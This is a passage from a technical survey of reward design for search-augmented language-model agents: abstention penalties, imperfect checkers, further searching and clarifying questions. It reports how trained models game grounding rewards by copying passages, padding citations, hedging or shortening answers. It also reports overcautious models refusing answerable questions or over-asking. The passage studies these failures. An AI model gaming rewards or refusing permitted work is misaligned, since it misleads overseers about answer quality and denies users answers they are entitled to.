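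A response in the required format earns 0.5 points, and choosing correctly between quoting the passages and declaring them insufficient earns 1 more. A model that correctly chooses to quote also earns points for how closely its quotation and answer match the references. A model that makes the wrong choice keeps only the 0.5 points. Answers from memory earn nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to guess.

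Although this scheme has no explicit λ, it implies a threshold. Let s be the chance that the passages are sufficient, and c the average points for the quotation and answer when they are. Quoting earns 0.5 + s(1 + c) on average, and declaring the passages insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − s). Quoting is better when

s > 1/(2 + c).

The threshold can't exceed 50%, and at c = 0.8 it is 36%. A designer who wants a more cautious model would have to deduct points for quoting when the evidence is missing.

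Zhao and colleagues measure how closely a quotation matches the reference with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "The yard employed 410 workers when it closed", a quotation that changes 410 to 640 shares seven of its eight words and scores 88%. A genuine quotation from another document, "Redundancy notices went to all 410 men", shares only the number and scores 13%. A program can catch altered quotations by checking that the exact words appear in the source, but recognising alternative evidence requires more references or a judge.

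The effect of GRACE training varied with the model and the questions. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B's recognition of cases with insufficient evidence rose from 42% to 75%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79% to 74%. On Wikipedia questions, both figures rose slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on answerable Wikipedia questions rose from 27% to 89%, but its recognition of insufficient cases fell from 89% to 45%. These tests count a lucky guess without a warning as wrong. The researchers ran each experiment once, and GRACE needs reference evidence for every training question.

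The GRACE paper also reports on a version that earned credit in training only when its quotation and answer matched the references exactly. This version answered 93% of answerable Wikipedia questions correctly, about the same as GRACE's 92%, but its quotation score was 22, compared with 70 for GRACE. An assessor who checked only the answers would have missed this difference. The comparison favours GRACE, since it uses the measure that GRACE was trained on.

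*Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026) replaces the reference quotation with a relevance score. A ranking model, like those that order search results, scores how relevant the language model's written reasoning is to the question. The reward is this score minus the score of the most relevant document, so it is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant than any single document. This encourages the language model to combine documents, but the score doesn't measure whether the documents support the reasoning. A paragraph about the shipyard's workforce is relevant whether it gives the number of workers as 410 or 640.

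A right answer also earns between 3 and 7 points, an amount that rises during training, and a wrong answer loses the same amount. When the documents lack the answer, the right response is a fixed refusal code. A needless refusal therefore loses as many points as a wrong answer. Under this part of the reward, a model with a 30% chance of being right should answer even if there is a 20% chance that the documents are insufficient. If the documents are certain to be sufficient, the model should always answer, however unlikely it is to be right.

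The trained model still refused too often. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on one question set and tested it on four. On average, it refused 90% of the questions whose evidence was missing, up from 63%. When the documents included both the evidence and distractors, its accuracy rose from 40% to 54%, but its needless refusals rose from 17% to 36%. Nearly all of the increase in needless refusals came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions whose documents often leave steps of the argument unstated. The model refused 86% of the answerable questions in that set. The relevance reward reduced needless refusals, which averaged 47% without it.

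### How checker errors limit the penalty

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of supported answers, and the reward treats every rejected answer as wrong. At λ = 9, an answer that is certain to be supported earns

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

The agent gains nothing by giving its best answers, because abstaining also earns 0. In general, if the checker rejects a share e of supported answers, λ must stay below (1 − e)/e for any answer to earn more than abstaining. The limit is 19 at a rejection rate of 5%, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%.

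Checkers also accept some unsupported answers. Let f be the share they accept, and let q now be the chance that an answer is supported. The checker accepts the answer with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)f, which must exceed λ/(1 + λ). Answering is therefore better when

q > (λ/(1 + λ) − f)/(1 − e − f).

| Penalty λ | Perfect checker | Rejects 10% of supported answers | Also accepts 10% of unsupported answers |
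|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

A very small penalty, by contrast, can encourage unsupported answers. If the checker accepts 10% of them and the penalty λ is 0.1, an unsupported answer earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01 on average, slightly more than abstaining.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct for such errors by adjusting the reward. One of their corrections makes the average reward equal to what a perfect checker would give. For the checker that rejects 10% of supported answers and accepts no unsupported ones, the reward for an accepted answer becomes about 2.11, and the penalty for a rejected one stays at 9. An answer certain to be supported then receives 0.9 × 2.11 − 0.1 × 9, or 1, on average, and the threshold returns to 90%. The designer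 must know the error rates, which Cai and colleagues estimate partly by putting some rejected answers through a second check.

This adjustment works only if the errors are spread evenly. A checker might accept every answer that uses one passage and reject every answer that combines two. Its overall error rate could still be 10%, but the agent would lose λ points each time it combined two passages and would learn to abstain on questions that require it. A designer should measure rejection rates separately for each kind of question.

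When the right answer is known, a separate grounding penalty also reduces the reward lost when the evidence check wrongly rejects an answer. Under EchoSpec's reward scheme, a right answer that fails the check still earns α. If α = 0.5 and the check wrongly rejects 10% of supported answers, a right and supported answer earns 0.95 on average, regardless of λ.

### How reliable model judges are

Recent measurements of false rejections are close to the 10% in the example. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared model judges with people on whether sources supported an AI system's claims. Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected three to five of the 55 claims that one annotator considered supported, and missed at most one of the 46 unsupported claims. Five rejections out of 55 would limit λ to 10. But the sample is small, so the true rejection rate could be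 anywhere from about 3% to 20%, and the limit from about 32 down to 4. GPT-5.2 also rejected 12 claims that a second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

Model judges of legal answers can be even stricter. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they were true but lacked detail. The test measured correctness, not citation support, but if a reward used such a judge, abstaining would earn more on average than answering, even correctly, at any λ above 5.7.

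Model judges and people agree closely on some tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judge assessed whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims, and each pair agreed on 89% to 91% of them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, classified citation problems much as a majority of three people did, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.88. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance and has a maximum of 1. The choice of judge can still affect the results. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with an annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The most accurate judge's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate judge's differed on up to 29%.

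Misleading citations are harder to judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many altered so that the source looked relevant but did not support the claim. Only 18% of the pairs were supported. On factual support, the judges' F1 scores, which fall with both false acceptances and false rejections, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A score of 0.75 means two errors for every three citations correctly accepted. The differences between the judges were too small to rank them, and more expensive models were not clearly better.

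Leung and colleagues also found that judges with similar F1 scores could differ substantially in their false acceptances and false rejections. This difference matters more to a designer than the F1 score, because training with a lenient judge would lead the agent to give unsupported answers, while training with a strict judge and a high λ would lead it to abstain.

Labels from a second model cannot always replace human labels. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), two frontier models labeled answers from four datasets, and their labels could back up human ones only on the easiest dataset, which consisted of short factual answers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists known weaknesses of model judges, including a preference for their own output, sensitivity to length and inconsistent verdicts, and recommends treating any single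 verdict as uncertain. People also disagree, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the ranking of fact-checking models. A designer should therefore have people label a sample of the agent's own answers and use it to estimate both error rates before choosing λ.

### How agents exploit the checks

A judge that is accurate before training may become less accurate during it, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. One risk is padding, in which the agent attaches many sources to a claim in case one of them supports it. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to write research reports, guards against this with two scores for each claim. Recall measures whether the cited sources together support the claim, and precision measures whether they are relevant to it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts the same design.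 Suppose an agent cites four sources, only one of which is relevant, and that source fully supports the claim. If precision is the share of sources that are relevant, recall is 1 and precision is 0.25, so their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.4, compared with 1 if the agent had cited only the relevant source.

An agent can still avoid claims that need support. In both designs, a statement without a citation earns full recall if the judge decides it needs none. A statement such as "Shipbuilding was an important industry" could therefore score better than a specific figure with an imperfect source.

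In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the reward is only the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in three ways and tested it on questions that call for long answers. An empty sentence here is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

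| Training | Reward score | Text copied from sources | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Support reward with a KL anchor | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Support reward with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

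The first trained model learned to copy short pieces of the passages, which almost always count as supported. The KL anchor prevented the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying produced mostly empty sentences and refusals. In all three cases the reward rose, but the exact-match score fell, meaning the answers contained fewer of the expected facts.

Pham and colleagues' remedy gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. It also compares individual sentences during training, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

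Hedged text could still pass all three tests. "The yard may have employed several hundred people" is original, adds something to the question and has support in the 1978 figure, but it doesn't give the workforce at closure. Comparing the response with a known answer catches this. In one test, Yang and colleagues hid the passage containing the childhood nickname of the American footballer Colin Kaepernick. Search-R1 responded with hedged text instead of abstaining, and its response counted as wrong.

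Shorter answers can also make an agent look better grounded than it is. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's factuality score improved during training largely because its outputs got shorter, leaving fewer statements to check. Developers would detect both this problem and the failures in Pham and colleagues' experiment if they tracked the grounding score together with answer length, refusals, and accuracy on questions with known answers.

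## When to search again

An agent whose evidence leaves it unsure can answer, abstain or search again. Searching again is worthwhile when the expected gain in score exceeds the penalty for searching. The gain comes entirely from better decisions, so a search adds nothing to the score if the agent would give the same answer whatever it found.

Let q be the agent's current chance of being right and c the cost of a search in points. Without searching, the agent can either answer or abstain, so the most it can expect is

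V(q) = max(0, (1 + λ)q − λ).

Suppose a search changes the agent's chance of being right to q₁ with probability w₁ or to q₂ with probability w₂. Searching once and then choosing is better than choosing now when

w₁V(q₁) + w₂V(q₂) − c > V(q).

### How the penalty affects searching

Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer and a search costs 0.1 points. With probability 0.6 the result supports the answer and leaves the agent 90% sure. With probability 0.4 it counts against the answer and leaves the agent 15% sure. (These average to 60%, as they must. An agent that expected a search to raise its confidence in an answer should already be more confident.)

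Answering at once earns 0.6 − 0.4λ on average. If the agent searches, answers after a good result and abstains after a bad one, it earns

0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1λ) − 0.1 = 0.44 − 0.06λ.

When λ is below about 0.18, the agent would answer even at 15%, so the search cannot change its decision and only subtracts 0.1 points from its reward.

| Penalty λ | Answer at once | Search first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
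| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | Search |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.35 | Search |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.26 | Search |
| 7 | −2.20 | 0.02 | Search |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.10 | Abstain |

Searching is best only when λ is between about 0.47 and 7.3. Below that range, the agent answers at once. Above it, the agent abstains at once, because even a 90% chance of being right brings too little expected reward to justify the search. Raising the penalty therefore encourages searching at first and then discourages it. If a designer raises λ from 0.3 to 10 to stop an agent from answering carelessly, the agent will abstain rather than search.

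The range of penalties that make another search worthwhile depends on how many points the search deducts and how much it changes the agent's confidence. If each search deducts 0.2 points, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 5.7. If the deduction stays at 0.1 but the search leaves the agent either 98% or 3% sure of its answer, the range widens to between 0.29 and about 41. When the penalty is large, better search tools may therefore increase evidence gathering more than any change to the reward would.

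The cost of a search must be in the same units as the penalty. For the billing company, one point is the £15 difference between a right answer and an abstention, so a search that costs £1.50 in computing and delay counts as 0.1 points. At the company's λ of 2.3, searching first is worth 0.3 points more than abstaining, or £4.50.

The example assumes that the search can only confirm or undermine the agent's current answer. A search that can supply a different answer has value even at λ = 0. Suppose the bad result also points to another answer that is 70% likely to be right. The agent then earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.72, by searching and 0.6 by answering at once.

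### Looking several searches ahead

When the agent can search more than once, the value of a search includes the option of searching again. The designer can calculate this value by working backwards from a state with no searches left, which is worth V(q). With one search left, a state is worth either V(q) or the average value of the states that the search may lead to minus c, whichever is larger. Repeating this step gives the value with two searches left, and so on.

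An agent that looks only one search ahead can stop too early. Suppose it must search for the archive that holds the shipyard's records before it can make the search in the example. Finding the archive doesn't change its confidence, so that search by itself is worth −0.1 points. But at λ = 3 it allows a second search worth 0.26 points, so the two together are worth 0.16 and the agent should make both.

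*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) penalized searches by multiplying the reward for a right answer by a discount γ, while wrong answers earned 0. Under this rule, one search is worthwhile when γ times the chance of being right afterwards is at least the chance of being right now. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is 60% sure should search only if it expects to be at least 67% sure of whatever answer it then gives.

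In a test on questions about obscure facts, with discounts between 0.1 and 0.65, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.213 per question when it always searched and 0.226 when it never searched. It averaged 0.283 when it decided for itself whether to search, and 0.293 when the prompt included a corrected estimate of its chance of answering from memory.

The estimates made a larger difference in a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could check boxes at a cost before choosing one. Stating the probability for each box raised the share of games in which the model followed the researchers' rule from 23% to 94%. (The rule as they describe it, to check a box unless one is more likely than γ to hold the prize, is not always optimal. With chances of 50%, 25% and 25% and γ = 0.6, choosing at once earns 0.5 and checking first earns at most 0.48.)

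Training on the discounted reward did not teach the model to judge when a test was worth the lost reward. In a task that involved reading data files, the agent could run its code straight away or first test which format the file used. After reinforcement learning, it always tested first, however much testing reduced the reward. A version trained with estimates of the likely format in its prompt did adapt to the size of the reduction, although its average reward was only slightly higher (0.268 versus 0.259).

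### Whether agents stop when searches keep failing

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgments of what they find. Each question needed facts from two Wikipedia articles, and the agent could take up to eight actions in a collection of ten paragraphs. They made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs about other subjects. Sometimes the tool failed throughout, sometimes it recovered after one to three results, and sometimes it worked at first and then failed. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that being asked could not influence the agent itself.

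The agents recognised 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results as useless but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered only 1 of 284. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of the 284 right.

The researchers then tried giving the agents more information. To see whether bad results made an agent stop, they compared agents at the same step. The "response to bad results" below is the share of agents that answered after only useless results, minus the share that answered when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. A positive figure means a longer run of useless results made answering more likely.

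| Condition | Right answers, Qwen3-8B | Response to bad results | Right answers, Qwen3-32B | Response to bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 44.8% | −6 points | 50.9% | −7 points |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −32 | 51.7% | +1 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 46.4% | −20 | 58.1% | 0 |
| Permission and a stated rule: answer after five useless results | 43.9% | −18 | 52.6% | +8 |
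| Stated budget and a price of 0.05 points per search | 45.8% | −19 | 57.5% | +9 |
| Enforced rule: only answering allowed after five useless results | 47.4% | +33 | 57.2% | +33 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 47.8% | +20 | 57.8% | +19 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Telling the three smaller models (7 to 8 billion parameters) their action budget made them answer mostly on their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer. They made about twice as many calls to a failing tool but got no more answers right.

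Stating the price had little effect on the open models beyond the effect of the budget. When the prompt included the price, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whether or not its search results were useful.

Under the enforced rule, the program that runs the agent removes every action except answering. This raised the average share of right answers by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule itself produces the positive response to bad results, so the gain in right answers is better evidence that the rule helps. But that gain alone doesn't show that an agent stops for good reasons, since the budget worked about as well for several models and better for Qwen2.5-7B.

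The limit of five suited the test, in which the tool recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by about 21 percentage points. A designer would have to base the limit on how the real tool fails.

The experiment also gave no credit for abstaining, so the rule forces ungrounded answers from memory. After five useless results, the smaller models' forced answers were right 15% to 17% of the time. For these models, abstaining would score better on average with any penalty λ above about 0.2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right 40% of the time, the break-even penalty is about 0.67. With a larger penalty, the same rule should usually end the search with "I don't know".

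### Abandoning an attempt for a fixed reward

An agent can also abstain partway through its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns a fixed reward r. At each token (a word or part of a word), a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the threshold for answering is r, and the model stops and abstains when the estimate falls below it.

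The tests of the method used mathematics problems, including a competition set called OlympiadBench. The best alternatives made the decision once, either before the model started reasoning or after a fixed number of tokens.

| Model on OlympiadBench | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy when answering 10% of problems, best alternative | Accuracy when answering 10% of problems, stopping at any point |
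|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

At this level of abstention, the Qwen model solves about 9 problems in 100 and gets about 1 wrong, compared with 43 solved and 57 wrong when it always answers. The exchange is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.6. (The paper remarks that a lower r gives more accurate answers, but in its results accuracy rises with abstention, which a higher r increases.)

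Waiting for evidence of trouble before abstaining uses some computing time. When the models abstained on 10% of problems, waiting saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding before the reasoning started, and when they abstained on 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many.

The rule can still make the model stop too early because it doesn't account for the option of abstaining later. Suppose abstaining earns 0.4 and the model has a 30% chance of success. Its next step is equally likely to reveal a line of reasoning with a 60% chance of success or a dead end. Under the rule, the model abstains at once and earns 0.4. If it instead takes the step and abstains only at a dead end, it earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average.

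Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting, and the calculation above for several searches includes it. They prove that their rule is optimal when the underlying model already reasons as well as possible, since such a model has nothing to learn from its own next words. The proof does not apply to searching, because a search agent learns from results that come from outside the model.

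### Guiding the decision during training

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule during training and then removes it. Its system, DeepControl, scores the result of each search by a weighted average of how new it is and how much it helps with the question. If this score stays below a set level for several searches in a row, a controller inserts the message "Stop searching".

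The controller can also prevent the model from answering too early. If recent searches have been useful but the model still gives the correct answer too low a probability, the controller prompts it to search once more. Checking that probability requires knowing the correct answer, so the main version of the rule works only in training. The controller intervenes less often as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it.

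On seven sets of questions, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected answer 47.9% of the time. That is 9.4 percentage points above a version of Search-R1 trained from the same instruction-tuned model, but less than 5 points above the stronger version. The system also controls how much of each document the agent sees, so not all of the gain comes from stopping better. In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing the stop and continue messages lowered the average from 41.1% to 38.0%. The tests measured only how often answers were right, so they do not show whether the controller helps an agent abstain when its searches fail.

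### Charging for each search

Rewarding agents only for right answers makes them search too much. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that after 50 steps of such training, an agent searched on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half its searches came after it had enough evidence. More searching can also make abstention worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered the accuracy of abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

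Deducting points for each search is an obvious remedy, but it can teach an agent to stop before it has what it needs. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time from memory and 60% after three searches. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, searching raises the expected score as long as the deduction per search is less than 0.4/3, or about 0.13 points. Early in training, when the agent still writes poor queries, three searches might raise its accuracy only to 26%. Any deduction above 0.02 points per search then favours answering from memory, and the agent may never learn to search well. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) gives a similar warning about strong penalties early in training.

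With a penalty for wrong answers, the agent instead fails by abstaining too early. At λ = 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If the agent loses more than 0.067 points for each of the three searches, it does best by abstaining at once.

Group normalisation can turn a small search penalty into a strong training signal. Suppose all ten attempts at a question fail, five after one search and five after two, and each attempt loses 0.01 points per search. The rewards differ by only 0.01, but subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1. The update therefore favours less searching on a question that may need more. Applying the penalty only to attempts that end in a right answer avoids this.

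Tang and colleagues observed the collapse that these calculations suggest. With a fixed charge for every search, their agent searched much less, became less accurate than one trained without a charge, and broke down around step 250. They then charged only for searches the agent did not need, which they identified by having it attempt each question with and without the search tool:

- If at least two attempts without searching succeeded, every search incurred a charge.
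- If only attempts with searching succeeded, a charge applied to searches beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt.
- In all other cases, searching was free.

The search penalty applied only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy had stopped improving under the ordinary reward. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 40.9% and 0.95 searches when the penalty applied from the start. A 7-billion-parameter version reached 48.7% with 0.97 searches, while the most accurate competing method reached 49.8% with 2.19. *LightSearcher* (2025) also limits its penalty to questions the model can answer from memory.

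Other experiments show how much the form of the penalty matters. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a rule that multiplied the reward by 0.9 if the agent used any tool, and the agent searched too little on questions that needed it. When the rule instead added 1 point for any tool call, the agent called tools on nearly every question. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% fall in accuracy under OTC, a reward that favours correct answers reached with fewer tool calls. However, AdaTIR is a competing method, and the comparison used mathematics problems instead of search and allowed the two methods different numbers of calls.

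Penalizing tool calls does not always reduce accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added an OTC term to the training of a model that checks scientific claims. Tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, while accuracy on two test sets rose by 4.24 and 5.14 percentage points. One possible reason is that the tools extract details from figures the model has already been given, so it may still have evidence when it skips a call.

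*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) penalizes missing evidence as well as calls. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs and lists the evidence they should produce. An attempt's penalty score is the number of calls divided by that estimate, plus the share of the listed evidence that the agent never found. Repeated calls count twice. If the estimate is five calls, an agent that finds everything in three has a penalty score of 0.6, while one that guesses without searching has a score of 1. Under the default settings, a right answer earns a reward of about 1.19 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a lucky guess earns less than a grounded answer.

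A comparison model with 27 billion parameters, trained with a conventional reward for efficiency, drifted towards making no calls, but none of the three CARE-PO models did. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools, most versions succeeded more often than before training and made fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls and became less accurate.

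Some designers reward searching instead. *LexiHorizon* (2026) raises an answer's reward by 0.5% per tool call, up to 15%, but adds nothing if the answer receives no credit. An agent that already has the answer can still increase its reward by making unnecessary calls. EchoSpec's bonus for reaching the deciding passage avoids this problem because a call that finds nothing new adds no reward.

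## When to ask the user

Asking the user helps when they know something the agent needs. In the Brannock shipyard example, the user can say whether they want the workforce at the 1983 closure or the 1991 one. If the yard closed only once and the agent can't find a workforce figure, asking the user doesn't help, because a user who knew the figure would not have asked for it. The agent then has to search further, abstain or hand the whole question over.

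Low confidence alone does not distinguish these cases, because the agent is unsure of its answer in both. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is low will bother users with questions they can't answer. A better test is whether the agent can name a missing detail that the user is likely to know and that would change the answer. Shi and colleagues' blackboard problem passes this test because it omits the starting number. Their experiment had no user to ask, so the best response was "I don't know", but in a conversation the agent could ask where the list starts.

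### What a question is worth

Let q be the agent's chance of being right if it answers now, q′ its chance after the user's reply, and c the cost of the question in points. Answering now earns (1 + λ)q − λ on average, and asking first earns (1 + λ)q′ − λ − c. The gain from asking is the difference:

(1 + λ)(q′ − q) − c.

Suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to the user meaning the 1983 closure and 30% to the 1991 closure. Once the year is clear, it gives the right figure 95% of the time. If it answers for 1983 without asking, its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%. Asking raises this by 28.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the deduction for asking is at most 0.285 points when λ = 0, or 0.57 points when λ = 1.

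The formula assumes that the agent would answer if it did not ask. When λ is above about 2, abstaining is better than answering with a 66.5% chance of being right, so the gain from asking is (1 + λ)q′ − λ − c.

| Penalty λ | Answer at once | Ask first, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.005 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
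| 3 | −0.34 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | −2.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | −5.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As with a further search, raising the penalty first increases the value of asking and then reduces it. For the billing company, where λ is about 2.3 and a point is worth £15, the question would be worth up to 0.83 points, or £12.50.

Asking also helps less when one reading is much more likely than the other. If the agent is 95% sure that the user means 1983, asking raises its chance of being right by less than 5 percentage points and adds at most 0.095 points to its expected reward at λ = 1. If the workforce was the same at both closures, asking adds nothing. Sometimes the agent can give a figure for each closure instead of asking, which takes more research but doesn't require the user to reply first.

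### Rewarding questions about missing details

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a model to ask for missing information. They took exam questions with known answers, had a language model remove or blur important details, and kept a list of the changes. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A second model, the judge, plays the user and reveals only what the agent asks for. It also decides which of the missing details each of the agent's questions covers.

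Their benchmark, AskBench, contains 400 questions altered in this way and 400 that include false claims stated with confidence. The training reward for missing details is:

| Turn | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
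| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers incorrectly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

The deduction for answering early applies even when the answer is right. If the rewards for successive turns add up, an agent that asks a pointless question and then answers incorrectly loses 1.8 points, less than it would lose by answering correctly at once. Every training question had something missing, so the agent never saw one it should have answered immediately. Since abstaining earns no credit, the best choice on the last turn is to guess.

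Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on a mix of math and medical questions. They also tested the model on IN3, a separate set of clear and vague requests.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers to altered questions | 33.2% | 61.5% | 56.7% |
| All missing details obtained before answering | 21.4% | 67.9% | 12.4% |
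| Asked again after obtaining every detail | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asked about vague IN3 requests | 64.7% | 94.1% | 11.8% |
| Answered clear IN3 requests without asking | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

The last row shows the over-asking that the reward encourages. The size of the effect is uncertain because all the reported rates for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had very few such requests. Gemini's results suggest that the missing details were not always essential, since it answered more than half of the altered questions correctly but rarely obtained everything on the list.

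A version trained on false claims corrected all of them before answering in 89% of cases, up from 19%. But its accuracy on these questions was 55%, below the 63% of the version trained on missing details, and it asked an unnecessary question in 46% of dialogues. When a user states something false, the agent usually needs to correct it, and a question may add nothing.

These results call for caution because the same judge was used in training and testing. On ordinary medical questions with nothing missing, accuracy rose from 65% to 94% in one version and 99% in the other. Learning to ask questions seems unlikely to explain these gains, and the models may partly have learned to give answers that the judge scores highly. Training still improved performance on the altered questions when a different judge scored them. When Zhao and colleagues compared three judges on 50 dialogues, each pair agreed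 on at least 96% of final answers but on only 60% to 80% of the scores for earlier turns, which determine the reward for asking.

### Rewarding what the reply adds

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, so it needs no list of missing details. A frozen reference model estimates this probability with and without the reply. The reward is 0.3 times the increase in the probability's natural logarithm, limited to between −0.15 and 0.6.

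In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The trained agent asks which period they mean, learns that it is 2019 and gives the right figure. An untrained model asks for "more context", receives a restatement of the question and answers incorrectly. Suppose the frozen model assigns a 40% probability to the right figure without a reply. If a reply raises this to 80%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21 points. If the reply is a restatement that leaves it at 40%, the reward is zero.

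This reward can't teach an agent to ask if it never asks during training, so Li and colleagues add a bonus based on labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that a query is ambiguous. The bonus averages 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking earns more when p is above one third. If not asking about a clear query also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half. Group normalisation reduces the difference between these thresholds because it rescales each query's rewards separately.

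The agent also earns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the words of its answer match the reference. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 1,300 dialogues, then used up to 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew the intended question. The main test, PACIFIC, consists of financial questions about tables and text, of which about 16% are ambiguous. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

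| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask every time | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the answer score | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer score and reply reward | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer score and ambiguity bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

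Never asking the user scored 0.31. Asking every time produced worse answers, even though questions carried no penalty. The ambiguity bonus accounted for most of the increase in asking, and the reply reward made the answers that followed a question more accurate.

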